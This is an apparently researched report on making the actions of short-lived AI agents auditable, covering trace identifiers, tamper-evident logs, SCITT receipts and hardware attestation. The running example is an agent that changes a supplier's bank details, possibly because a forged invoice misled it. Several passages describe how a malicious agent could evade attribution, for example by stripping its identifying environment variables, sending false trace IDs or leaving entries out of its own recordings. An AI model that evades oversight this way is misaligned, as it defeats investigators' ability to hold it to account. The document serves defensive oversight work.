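  "trace_id": "7c1e5a90b2d84f36a1c0e97f3b5d2846",
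  "parent_id": "int-2",
  "timestamp": "10:00:31",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "helper-7" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "ana" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "payments",
    "operation": "update_bank_details"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["ana", "coordinator", "invoice-agent-3", "helper-7"],
  "authorization": { "scope": ["suppliers:write"] }
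}
```

The investigator can now trace the altered row to Ana in one search. The entry still lacks the old and new account numbers, because the sample has fields for the target and the operation but not for the values. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names as placeholders, and a company that copied them today would have to add the account numbers or their hashes.

The end record helps investigators detect misused credentials and missing records. If someone used the helper's credential at 10:40, end-7 would show that the helper had finished almost 40 minutes earlier, and the investigator could start looking into a possible theft. If end-7 counts one change and the payment system has two, or none, a record is missing or something else used the helper's name. The framework should write the end record, because a helper that crashes can't. If the framework runs on the same machine as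 the helper and both fail, a program elsewhere has to detect the loss of contact and record it.

A parent identifier that matches no record indicates that a record was lost or deleted. But a record that no other record refers to can disappear without breaking any link. The most important entry in the table, act-1, is one of these, and only the count in end-7 would show that it was missing.

Linking the model provider's log requires a separate identifier. Providers commonly return a request number with each response. If the framework saves that number beside the trace identifier, the company can ask the provider about the helper's exact requests. Without it, the provider would have to search by account and time.

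### An agent's session in Amazon's log

Companies can do some of this without waiting for a new standard. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates how to put an agent's session identifier into CloudTrail, Amazon's log of calls to its cloud services. It addresses the case where engineers run coding agents on their own laptops and the company wants to know whether the engineer or the agent made a particular call.

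1. When a coding agent runs a command, it sets environment variables, which are named values that the command can read. Claude Code, Codex and another agent called Amp each include an identifier for the current session or thread.
2. A small program that fetches Amazon credentials looks for these variables and reports what it finds to an identity provider.
3. The identity provider issues a signed token containing the person's name, the agent's name, the session identifier and the laptop's serial number.
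4. Amazon copies these details into CloudTrail, using a recent feature called trusted identity propagation.

The second step would not work if an agent could impersonate the small program and send a false report. Steele keeps the program's private key in the Mac's secure hardware, where no other program can use it. Steele also relies on App Attest, which came to Macs with macOS 27 and lets a server check that a request came from an untampered copy of an app. Steele encrypts saved credentials together with the result of the agent check, so an agent can't simply read credentials that the program fetched for the engineer.

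The sample entry records a call made on 1 December under the session name aidan@amp, on behalf of the user aidan, with the identifier of an Amp thread. An investigator could use that identifier to find the agent's conversation. Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default, so a Claude Code transcript would still be available on day 21.

The demonstration relies on the variables without verifying them. The secure hardware shows which program made the report, but the program only repeats what it finds, and Steele calls the detection "best-effort". A malicious agent could remove the variables before running the command and detach the command from its own process. CloudTrail would then attribute the call to the engineer alone. An entry that names an agent is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent made the call, but the lack of a name is poor evidence that a person did. Steele suggests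 that companies could let people open certain files and refuse the same request from an agent, but a malicious agent could evade that rule in the same way.

The sample entry has a field for the basis of the detection, set to "env" for environment variables. More logs should have one, since it lets a later reader judge how far to trust the label. Steele presents the work as an aid to operations rather than a security barrier. An AI wrote all of the code, and Steele admits not reviewing it closely.

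Ana's company would get less from it because her agents run in the cloud and the sample entry has no parent identifier. If all six agents shared a session, CloudTrail would connect the edit to the job but not to the helper.

### The AUDIT session at the IETF

Common formats would let different companies link their logs, but the IETF hasn't agreed on any yet. In May 2026 Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft requested a "birds of a feather" session, an exploratory meeting that often comes before a new working group. They called the effort AUDIT and expected about 100 people to attend. The history page of IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) shows that the request's status changed to "Declined" on 6 July, but gives no reason.

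The session took place four months later at IETF 127 in San Francisco, and Flanagan counted it among the meetings there that dealt with identifying agents. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions. It included short talks on uses by consumers, by companies setting up cloud services, and in auditing audio and text, followed by half an hour of open discussion about the proposed group's scope. The last item before the wrap-up was ten minutes of questions to the room, which such sessions usually use to gauge support for forming a group. No minutes or record of a vote has been found, so the outcome is unknown. For now, companies can rely on Trace Context, but the audit architecture is still a proposal by two people.

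### Identifiers that nobody has proved

A trace identifier is only a claim by the program that sends it. An agent in another department could copy the identifier from Ana's job, and the agent's records would turn up in the investigator's search. A misled helper with a tool for making its own web requests could start a new trace, and the search would miss its records. Workload identity makes it hard for the helper to pose as another program, but doesn't stop it from sending the wrong trace identifier.

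Kühlewind and Birkholz allow the audit context to go inside the access token, which solves much of this problem. The authorization server signs the token, so the helper can't alter the trace identifier without invalidating the signature. Systems that accept a plain API key don't have this protection.

Whoever runs a log can edit it. Defenders of ordinary logs can answer that linked records are much harder to falsify than a single one. If an administrator deleted the helper's start record in the second week, the task message would still list start-7 as its parent, and the payment system would still show an edit by helper-7. Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on this kind of corroboration, so they trust the audit store only partially.

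This answer works well when different people control the logs. It fails if one administrator at Ana's company can write to both the framework's log and the payment system's, because that person could change both to match. Changing only the account number would be even easier, because every identifier would stay the same. The model provider may have a copy of the number that the helper's model asked to save, which the administrator can't reach, but only if the provider keeps its logs for 21 days. Otherwise, the company needs a log where such an edit can be detected.

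## Keeping records in a log whose changes can be detected

People who favour tamper-evident logs argue that a record counts as evidence only if its keeper could not have altered it unnoticed. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an IETF standard for such logs by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, is meant to stop the makers of important statements from hiding or destroying inconvenient evidence. Ana's company could be in that position if the supplier sued, because its defence would rely on its own records.

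The rule is slightly too strict, because an editable record is still some evidence when an independent copy matches it. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who repeats a calculation find out that an entry has changed, but it doesn't stop an administrator from changing one.

### A hash chain over four records

The simplest design links records much as the actor-chain draft links its step proofs, with each hash depending on the one before it. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the records and H is a hash function, the log stores

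hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

beside each record, beginning from an agreed value h₀. Suppose a collector, a program outside the agents' machine, receives the four main records of the helper's run and chains them. In the second week the administrator changes the account number in act-1 to hide where the money went. The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters.

| Record | Hash stored on the first day | Hash recomputed after the change |
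|---|---|---|
| start-7: the helper starts | 8c1f | 8c1f |
| int-2: the helper receives its task message | 27ae | 27ae |
| act-1: the bank details change | d94b | 5f03 |
| end-7: the helper ends | 61c8 | b2e7 |

If the administrator changes only the record, the investigator computes 5f03 but finds d94b in the log. Replacing d94b with 5f03 moves the mismatch to end-7. A careful administrator would replace both hashes, making the whole log consistent. Only someone who had kept the old final hash, 61c8, could then detect the change.

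The company therefore has to protect one short value instead of a whole log. It could send the latest hash every minute to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as the company's auditor. Each copy makes changes to any earlier record detectable. The administrator would have at most a minute to rewrite the helper's entries undetected, and nobody would know yet that those entries mattered.

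Short-lived agents make it harder to decide how many chains to keep. With a single chain, all records go into one sequence, so agents that write at the same moment have to take turns. With one chain per agent, no agent has to wait, but the company collects thousands of very short chains, and an administrator could delete an entire chain without breaking any other. The framework can make such a deletion detectable by copying the helper's last hash into the third sub-agent's chain when the helper reports back. If the framework does the same for every parent agent, the coordinating agent's final hash covers the chains of all six agents.

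### Keys that the recorder destroys as it goes

A hash chain contains no secret, so anyone with access to it can compute a replacement. Bellare and Yee (1997) and Schneier and Kelsey (1998) added a key that keeps changing. They wanted existing entries to remain trustworthy even if an intruder later took over the machine that writes the log.

In Schneier and Kelsey's version, the recorder and a trusted server elsewhere both start with a secret key, k₁. For each record, the recorder computes a check value with HMAC, the keyed hash that macaroons use. It then derives the next key and erases the old one:

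tᵢ = HMAC(kᵢ, hᵢ)

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

Bellare and Yee change the key once per period instead of once per record, but the principle is the same. Suppose the framework keeps such a key for the helper, and the third record is the tool call at 10:00:31. An intruder who breaks in at 10:00:32 finds k₄ and can derive k₅ from it, then write anything about what happens next. But because a hash can't be run backwards, the intruder can't recover k₃ to forge a different tool call. On day 21 the trusted server can work forward from k₁ and check every value.

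This suits short-lived agents well. A long-running server always has a usable key in memory that an intruder could find. The helper's recorder writes its last entry at 10:00:33 and then erases its last key, so nobody who breaks in later can alter or extend the helper's records. Ending the agent destroys a lot of evidence, but it also protects the entries already made. This works only if every copy of the keys is erased. If the host had saved a snapshot of the machine at 10:00:22, anyone with that snapshot would have k₃ and could rewrite the tool call.

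Changing keys doesn't protect the end of the log. If the intruder deletes the last two records, the first two still pass every check. Schneier and Kelsey therefore have the recorder write a closing record before it erases the final key. The framework's end record can serve as this closing record if it has its own check value. Someone who deleted the tool call in the second week would need k₃ to write a false closing record in its place. If a log has no closing record, it is incomplete, but a reader can't tell from the log alone whether the recorder crashed or someone cut off the end.

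*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) also links an agent's signed records by their hashes. In the June version, hosted by the IETF, Toraman acknowledges that a self-signed chain can't by itself reveal that its final records are missing, or stop its keeper from showing different histories to different readers. The profile relies on an outside log for both.

Schneier and Kelsey's design also depends on the trusted server, because whoever controls k₁ can forge the whole log. That may be acceptable for the company's own investigation, but the supplier would want a check that doesn't involve anyone's secret.

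### Finding one record among a million

Hash chains are slow to check. An auditor who has only the latest hash of a chain of 1,048,576 records needs all of the records to check the first one. At 2 kilobytes each, they total about 2 gigabytes, and most of them concern other parties.

A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, solves both problems. The log hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. This is the root, and the log's operator signs it. Take a log of eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, with the bank details record last. To prove that the record is there, the operator supplies three hashes:

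1. The auditor combines the hash of entry 6 with the hash of the record, which gives a hash for entries 6 and 7.
2. The auditor combines that with the hash covering entries 4 and 5, which gives a hash for entries 4 to 7.
3. The auditor combines that with the hash covering entries 0 to 3, which gives the root.

If the result matches the signed root, the record is in the log at that position. This is called an inclusion proof. Birkholz and colleagues print a sample receipt that also has eight entries, position 7 and three hashes. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The company could give the supplier the record about its bank details and those 640 bytes without handing over any other supplier's record.

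A consistency proof shows that a log has changed only by having entries added to the end. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had eight entries, and it now has 16. The operator supplies one hash, covering entries 8 to 15 (counting from 0). The auditor combines it with the saved root, and if the result matches the new root, the first eight entries are unchanged and in the same order. Other sizes need a few more hashes. If the administrator had altered entry 7, the operator couldn't find a hash that produced the new root when combined with the saved one. The auditor can check a log of any size this way by keeping one root and asking for a short proof now and then.

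Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use, made both kinds of proof common. A standard from the IETF (2026) defines a compact shared encoding for these proofs, so one company's software can check another company's log.

### Checking the helper's signature after expiry

The helper's certificate will have expired by day 21, a problem that Birkholz and colleagues list for digital signatures in general.

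Sigstore, the system that Red Hat uses to sign agent cards, solves this. Its certificates last only ten minutes, but a verifier checks whether the certificate was valid when an independent party first saw the signature, so the signature can still be verified after the certificate expires. Ana's company could use the same method for the helper, probably with its own certificate authority and log, since Sigstore's main log is public.

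| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:20 | The authority issues the helper's certificate, valid until 10:10:20 |
| 10:00:31 | The framework signs the record of the tool call with the helper's key |
| 10:00:32 | The log adds the record, signature and certificate, and an independent service signs the time |
| 10:00:33 | The helper ends and the framework erases the key |

The investigator makes four checks on day 21:

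1. The public key in the saved certificate fits the signature on the record.
2. The authority's public key from that day fits the signature on the certificate.
3. The record and its inclusion proof lead to a root that the log signed.
4. The independent time, 10:00:32, falls between 10:00:20 and 10:10:20.

A record forged with a stolen key in the second week would get a timestamp from that week and fail the fourth check. If a thief used the key at 10:05, the forged record would pass all four checks, but the helper's end record would show that the helper was no longer running.

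The independent time shows only that the signature existed by 10:00:32. The certificate suggests that it was made no earlier than 10:00:20, if the key was new. That 12-second range is too wide to settle whether the payment or the change to the bank details came first. The payment system could help by submitting a record of each event as it happens, but the log fixes the order in which records arrive, which may not be the order in which the events happened.

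Companies copying this design could easily forget the timestamp. Sigstore's original log signed the time of each entry, but the version released in 2025 leaves this to a separate timestamping service. Without a timestamp, an inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log but not when it was added. An old root can sometimes show the latest time a record could have been added. If the auditor saved a signed root on the first evening, when the log had 5,000 entries, and a consistency proof connects it to today's log, then the first 5,000 records were all in the log by that evening.

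### SCITT statements and receipts

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is the IETF's general version of this arrangement. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues wrote the standard for software supply chains, where the statements might be test results or lists of components, but say that it also works for other kinds of statement. An issuer signs a statement about something. A transparency service, which runs the log, then registers it in five steps:

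1. It authenticates the client that submits the statement. The client need not be the issuer.
2. It verifies the issuer's signature and checks that the required fields are there.
3. It applies its registration policy, the operator's own rules for what the log accepts.
4. It adds the statement to the log.
5. It returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.

The second step is useful for short-lived agents because it happens while their certificates are still valid. The service has to trace the issuer's certificate back to an authority it trusts and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the check later. On day 21, if the investigator trusts the service, they may rely on the receipt without verifying the helper's signature again. The registration policy must also be an entry in the log, so that an operator can't quietly relax the rules and later deny it.

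The standard by Birkholz and colleagues lets a client register statements for other issuers and request a receipt for any issuer's statement, so the collector could do both after the helper has ended. A service can also issue a new receipt for an old statement, which could mislead an investigator about when the statement was registered. The standard defines the registration time as when the service added the statement, but its sample receipt contains only the algorithm, key, tree type, issuer, subject and proof, not the time. The format allows extra fields, so a company that wants to date its agents' signatures should choose a service that includes the registration time in its receipts.

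An issuer can register a statement's hash when the statement is too large or too sensitive to send. This keeps account numbers out of an outside log and makes it easier to comply if personal data must later be erased. But the company then has to keep the statement. If a clean-up script later deletes it, the receipt proves only that some record with that hash once existed.

SCITT's core has been a standard since June 2026. In July, the IETF status page *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed the programming interface as awaiting final editing before publication. It also listed 14 related drafts, at least six of them about the actions of AI agents, but these were individual proposals that the working group had not adopted. A company can therefore build the log to a published standard, but there is no agreement yet on what an agent's entry should contain.

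### A signed record of the whole conversation

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for the log's content. It puts one agent's entire session in a single file, whereas Birkholz and Kühlewind's audit architecture documents a job in four types of record written by different systems. The file must name the session, the model and its provider, then list the entries in order. An entry can be a message, a tool call, a tool's result, a piece of the model's reasoning or a system event such as a change of permissions.

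A tool call must include the input to the tool. The helper's record would therefore contain the new account number, which is missing from the sample entry in the audit architecture. It would also contain the task message and whatever the helper read, so the investigator could look for a forged invoice.

The format still leaves gaps that matter in Ana's case:

- **Authority.** There is no dedicated field for the principal or the parent agent. The third sub-agent's task message would have the type "user", the same as a message from a person, so an investigator could mistake it for Ana's own words.
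- **Time.** Every entry may have a timestamp, but none needs one.
- **Reasoning.** Some model providers encrypt it, and an auditor then needs the provider's help to read it.

Companies may add their own fields, so they can easily fill the first two gaps if they remember to, but the third is outside their control.

The recorder signs the file together with a header that names the issuer and the subject. The record also includes a short summary with the session identifier, the start and end times and a hash of the file, so that software can sort records without opening them. The signature doesn't cover this summary, so anyone could change the start time in it without invalidating the signature. If the company registers the record with a SCITT service, the summary won't reach the log, because the service has to empty that part of the statement first. The file itself should therefore contain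 the start and end times.

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele require the recorder to sign after the conversation ends or at defined checkpoints, and warn that nobody can detect changes made before it signs. If the helper had crashed at 10:00:32, a recorder waiting for the conversation to end might have signed nothing. With a checkpoint after each tool call, the recorder would have signed the account number about a second earlier.

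The draft's first goal is to assure readers that a recording matches the actual conversation. Its security section supports a weaker claim. A valid signature shows who produced the record, but not that the record is true. The signer's timestamps are unverified, and an agent that controls its own recording can leave things out. If the signature is the only evidence, the signer can also claim later that somebody stole the key. The draft recommends a transparency service for independent evidence of the time. The August 2026 revision by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele keeps the same basic format.

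### What the logging costs

Measurements from real agent systems would help a company decide how much to log, but research on agent traces has mostly focused on other questions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording and explaining what agents do, and found little reporting of tamper-evident traces. The review started with 15 chosen works and followed their citations, so it may have missed some systems that keep such traces.

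By a rough estimate, the cryptography needs little computing time or storage. A current server can hash a 2-kilobyte record in about ten microseconds and make a common type of signature in well under a millisecond. A log that kept only hashes would need about 34 megabytes for 1,048,576 records, or twice that if it kept the whole tree.

Waiting for the log takes much longer. If a registration takes 50 milliseconds and the helper waits for a receipt after each of its four records, logging adds 0.2 seconds to a 13-second run, or about 1.5%. SCITT also lets a service register statements in batches. With one batch per second, the four waits could add as much as four seconds, almost a third of the 13-second run.

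The helper can wait for a receipt only before an action that is hard to undo, such as changing bank details, while the collector gathers the other receipts in the background. This leaves a short period when records have left the agents' machine but haven't reached the log, and someone who controlled the collector could still change them.

### Records that never reached the log

A log can't protect a record that nobody submitted. If a faulty framework sent the helper's start and end records but not its tool call, every proof would succeed and the log would contain no trace of the edit. Several SCITT drafts address this problem.

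*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) puts the check into the registration policy. The company operating the agents signs the records, an independent custodian runs the log, and the policy requires an intact hash chain, timestamps in order and a complete sequence. A custodian that enforced this policy would have rejected the helper's fourth record if the third was missing, and the company would have learned of the gap within seconds instead of on day 21. But the custodian has nothing to reject if the framework stops sending records or never starts.

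IETF's *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026) registers a permit and pairs it with a closure record. If the investigator found a permit at 10:00:30 with no closure, they would know that the helper had been about to act and that something was missing. This works even if the helper crashes, because the permit is registered before the helper acts. A separate draft in the IETF archive, on "Agent Action Capsules", separates whether an action was permitted from what the agent did. It also covers blocked actions, so an investigator could distinguish a blocked edit from an unrecorded one.

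The payment system could go further and refuse to change bank details unless the request came with a receipt. Chrome already has a similar rule for websites. It rejects newly issued certificates that lack evidence of submission to Certificate Transparency logs, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to submit them. If the payment system had required receipts, the helper couldn't have used it to make an unlogged edit, however faulty the helper's framework was, although an administrator with direct access to the database still could have made one.

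The comparison with browsers is inexact because a Certificate Transparency log can immediately return a signed promise to add the certificate later, usually within a day. But a SCITT service must register a statement before it releases the receipt, so the helper would have to wait. A second's delay seems reasonable for a change that redirects a supplier's money.

### False entries

A tamper-evident log can't detect that a record was false when it was written. If the framework falsely records that the helper asked for the old account number, the log will still prove on day 21 that the record hasn't changed since 10:00:32. Transcripts with faked tool calls, like those from the Hugging Face incident, would pass the same checks. The June version of Toraman's draft claimed too much by describing records of what an agent "did". In August, Toraman narrowed this to what the agent "was recorded as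 doing".

Controlling who may submit records helps a little. In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, posted to the SCITT mailing list, Brooks (2026) suggests that a service verify an identifier, a hash of data about the submitter, before processing anything. His company protects its own registry this way. The check can keep out unknown submitters, but the company's own framework would pass it and could still submit a false record.

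Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues accept that transparency doesn't prevent dishonest issuers, but argue that it makes them accountable. That is a fair defence, because a tamper-evident log forces anyone falsifying a record to do it when the record is first made. An administrator can edit an ordinary log after the supplier complains, having seen which records are damaging. In a tamper-evident log, the administrator would have to enter the false record at 10:00:32, before anyone knows what an investigator will ask or which other records will contradict it. If the payment system's entry went into the log in the same second, it would contain the account number that the helper actually saved, and an administrator who hadn't planned the fraud in advance couldn't make the two agree. The log offers little protection against someone who had planned it and controlled both systems that morning.

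### Two histories from one operator

The operator of a log can cheat without altering any entry a reader has already seen, by showing different readers different trees, which is called equivocation. For example, it could keep one tree with the true bank details record at position 7 and another with a false record there. It could sign both roots, then show the first tree to the investigator and the second to the supplier, and every proof would work for both of them. SCITT requires that everyone with access to a log sees the same sequence of statements, but the method for ensuring this depends on the data structure the operator chooses.

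The two readers can catch the operator by comparing roots. Two different roots for the same log at the same size, both signed by the operator, prove that the operator cheated. Ordinary readers seldom compare roots, so some public logs use witnesses. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof between the two. Suppose a log has five witnesses, and readers accept only roots signed by at least three of them. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which only a dishonest or faulty witness would do.

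A private log for Ana's company would be more exposed to equivocation than a public one, because it might have only two or three readers and the company that runs it would be a party to the dispute. Emirdag's independent custodian would control the log instead of the company, but the custodian could still equivocate. SCITT also allows the company to register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts, so a false history would need the cooperation of every service whose receipt the reader checks. Another draft on the IETF status page proposes anchoring a log's times in Bitcoin, whose history thousands of computers already share.

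Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues mention trusted hardware as another way to protect a log. The operator would run the log's software in a part of the processor that its staff can't tamper with. The supplier would then need evidence that the machine was running that software.

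## Proving what ran with hardware evidence or cryptographic proofs

Proponents of hardware evidence and cryptographic proofs point out that an agent's credentials, delegation chains and logs all depend on some program working as intended, and that whoever runs the machine can change the program. They conclude that the execution itself should produce evidence that an outsider can check. This evidence can come from the processor that ran the program, or it can be a mathematical proof of the calculation.

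### The roles in remote attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the IETF's general model of remote attestation. The attester is the machine being examined, and it produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with known good values and signs a result. The relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the machine. For example, a bank's system might refuse to transact with a computer that may be compromised. In Ana's job, the helper's machine would be the attester, an outside auditor could run the verifier, and the payment system would be the relying party.

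The evidence can reach the payment system by two routes. In the "passport" model, the helper gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to the payment system. In the "background-check" model, the helper gives its evidence to the payment system, which sends it to the verifier to check. The passport model is quicker at the time of the edit, because the helper can collect its result beforehand. But the helper's copy disappears at 10:00:33, so the payment system has to save its own. With a background check, the evidence passes through the payment system and the verifier, which both keep running after the helper is gone.

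An attacker could save evidence from a healthy machine and replay it after breaking in, so the verifier needs to know that the evidence is fresh. A signed timestamp works if the machine has a trustworthy clock. Otherwise, the verifier can send an unpredictable number (a nonce) for the machine to sign along with its evidence, which proves that the machine signed after the verifier chose the number. A third method is to send all machines a new shared value at regular intervals, and each machine includes the latest value in its evidence. This suits a burst of short-lived agents because no agent has to wait for its own nonce.

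Only the verifier that chose a nonce can use it on its own to confirm that the evidence is fresh. On day 21, the investigator has to rely on the verifier's record of when it sent the nonce, or on a log receipt for the evidence.

### From measurement to signature

Hardware evidence of what ran usually comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so even the operating system can't read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists versions from Intel, AMD and Arm. Cloud providers already sell this technology as "confidential computing", according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026).

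A typical design connects a signature to a program as follows:

1. The processor hashes the software as it loads it. This hash, M, is the measurement.
2. The program starts and makes a key pair in its protected memory. The private key never leaves.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, n.
4. The processor signs a report containing M and a hash of the program's public key pk and the nonce: report = Sign(M, H(pk, n)). A certificate from the manufacturer vouches for the key that the processor signs with.
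5. The verifier checks the signature, compares M with the approved value, and confirms the nonce.
6. The program uses its private key to sign its requests and records.

If the helper had signed its 10:00:31 request with such a key, the investigator could show that the signature came from a program that was the approved version when it started. SPIRE's identity check can't show this if someone has taken over the operating system. Ana's four sub-agents would all have the same measurement, but each would make its own key. Otsuka and colleagues argue that anyone can copy a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so no one can ensure that an instance is unique without tying it to hardware.

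The recorded time needs separate proof. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no internal clock, so the "10:00:31" in the helper's record would come from the operator's clock. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes combining this kind of attestation with packaged records of an agent's actions. That combination would also need an independent timestamp.

### A helper that runs for 13 seconds

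If the helper had its own TEE, the protected machine would have had to start, produce its evidence and pass the check within the 11 seconds before the edit. No published measurement of these steps for a short-lived agent has turned up. For the nearest figures, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) ran a network service inside and outside Intel's TEE in *VET Your Agent*. Setting up a session took 1.7 seconds inside and 1.5 seconds outside, but the service was already running, so neither figure includes starting the machine. They also estimate that a program takes between 1 and 1.3 times as long in a TEE as outside one, so the helper's 13 seconds would become 17 at most.

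The machine's startup time could easily matter more. If a protected virtual machine took ten seconds to boot, the helper would have had one second left to read its instructions, call a model and make the edit.

A company can avoid this delay by measuring one long-lived host that starts many agents. Birkholz and colleagues describe attestation in layers, where each layer measures the next before starting it. A computer's built-in firmware measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system could measure an application. One layer may also measure several programs. Ana's company could start a protected host at 08:00, have the verifier check it, and let the framework on that host measure every agent it starts. At 10:00:20 the framework would take about a millisecond to hash the helper's program and instructions and sign the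 hashes with a key tied to the morning's report.

This approach adds a link of trust, because the hardware attests to the framework and the framework attests to the helper. A helper that exploited a flaw in the framework could change what the framework signs about that helper. The morning's measurement also describes how the host started, so it would stay the same if an intruder took over the running framework at 09:30. Restarting the host every hour would limit how long such an intrusion could last. For agents that run for seconds, a measured host still seems more practical, provided that its framework is small enough for someone to review.

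### Trust in the chip maker

Attestation moves trust from the machine's operator to the manufacturer of its processor, and critics object that this is all it does. The verifier accepts a report because it has stored the manufacturer's key, but it cannot inspect the chip. Researchers have published attacks that extract secret keys from such hardware, which would let an attacker sign false reports.

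Shifting trust to the chip maker can still be worthwhile, because Ana's company has a stake in any dispute over the records and the chip maker doesn't. Who owns the machine also matters. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession makes some attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises more than one that belongs to somebody else. For the supplier, a report from a large cloud provider's machine is better evidence than one from a server in the company's basement.

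### The same program with a different prompt

A measurement of the helper's program, like the hash of its container image, can't reveal a forged invoice, which changes what the helper does without changing the program. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) therefore argues that verified hardware is not enough to govern agents, and that attestation must also cover an agent's capabilities.

One response is to measure more. Just before an agent's model runs, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the model, the code of each approved tool, and a SHA-256 hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions). Any mismatch stops the agent. The design exists only as a simulation, in which the same process makes and checks the measurements without signing them. The design also doesn't recheck agents that the request reaches later in other organisations.

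This would detect changes to the helper's standing instructions, but not a bad task message. The third sub-agent wrote that message at 10:00:20, so nobody could have approved its hash in advance.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, which attests behaviour instead and is meant for agents on shared supercomputers. AEGIS derives limits from the job someone authorized, then attests whether the agent's observed actions stay within them. It also looks for patterns across agents on different machines. If the limits for Ana's job had allowed only payments, AEGIS could have flagged the edit at 10:00:31, but someone would still have had to decide whether her request covered the edit.

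### The model on someone else's server

Ana's agents probably call a model over the internet, so the model is outside any TEE the company runs. A measured framework could sign a record of the reply it received, but the hardware evidence would cover only the company's end of the connection.

The provider could run the model in its own TEE. Anthropic has described tools for showing that encrypted data is readable only on servers proven to be trustworthy. Its stated aims are to protect its models' weights and its users' data. The same tools could help an investigator, but only if the provider gave customers evidence for each call, which customers can't force it to do.

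Grigor and colleagues therefore look for proof that doesn't require the provider to change anything. Their framework, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), treats the host as the main attacker. The host may swap the model, alter inputs, or invent, suppress or selectively reveal outputs. VET assumes that the host can't break standard cryptography and that the outside services the agent calls behave as specified. The paper cites real cases of developers impersonating their own agents for financial gain.

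Each agent in VET has an identity document that lists its model and tools, with a way to verify each of them. The sample document, for a trading agent, names a version of GPT-4o and its web address. It also contains hashes of the two small programs that build requests and read replies, and the public key of a notary, an independent service that vouches for web traffic. A hash of the whole document is the agent's identifier, so changing the model changes the identifier. Ana's four sub-agents would share an identifier because they have the same configuration.

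The host collects a separate proof for each model call and tool call. The proofs can be of different kinds, such as a TEE report for one tool and a notary's signature for another. To check the helper's request to change the bank details, the investigator would verify every proof, confirm that the steps fit together, and find the request in the model's output. Grigor and colleagues prove that this combination is sound if each part is. If the steps fit together, a false request could pass only if at least one proof were forged, which the soundness of that kind of proof rules out. An attacker who can defeat any one kind of proof can therefore defeat the whole combination.

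### Notarized web traffic

An ordinary saved copy of an encrypted web session proves little to an outsider. Both ends hold the same session keys, so the company could have written the provider's replies itself. Web proofs prevent this by dividing the company's side of the connection between the framework and a notary:

1. The framework and the notary open a connection to the model provider together. Neither can complete it alone.
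2. They carry out the encryption jointly, in a way that lets only the framework read the text.
3. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript. Like a hash, the commitment fixes the text without revealing it.
4. The framework later reveals the parts it chooses, leaving out secrets such as the API key. A verifier checks those parts against the notary's signature.

If the company had kept the transcript, the investigator in Ana's case could show that the provider's server received the text of the forged invoice and replied with a request to change the account. The framework couldn't have fabricated that exchange without the notary's help.

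A simpler alternative is a TEE proxy, an attested program that passes messages between the framework and the provider and signs them. It adds little delay, but it handles the messages and the API key unencrypted, so their secrecy depends on the hardware.

Grigor and colleagues timed both methods with short messages, sending 500 bytes and receiving about a kilobyte. The table gives the average seconds per message.

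| Model | Direct | TEE proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

According to the paper's abstract, the notary's overhead is typically under three times the direct call. This is true for the first message, but by the 32nd it is no longer true for four of the five models. The delay grows because each call resends the whole conversation, which the notary must process in full. Opening the next message's connection while the current one is still in use hides some of the set-up time.

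A short life is an advantage here. Three calls from the helper to Claude Haiku 4.5 would take about 5.4 seconds directly and about 9 seconds with a notary, including 1.5 seconds of set-up and ignoring the small growth between calls. The helper could still have made the edit by 10:00:31. Data size is a bigger problem. The researchers' own notary accepted 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, and a public notary accepted only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data, so a scanned invoice could exceed either limit.

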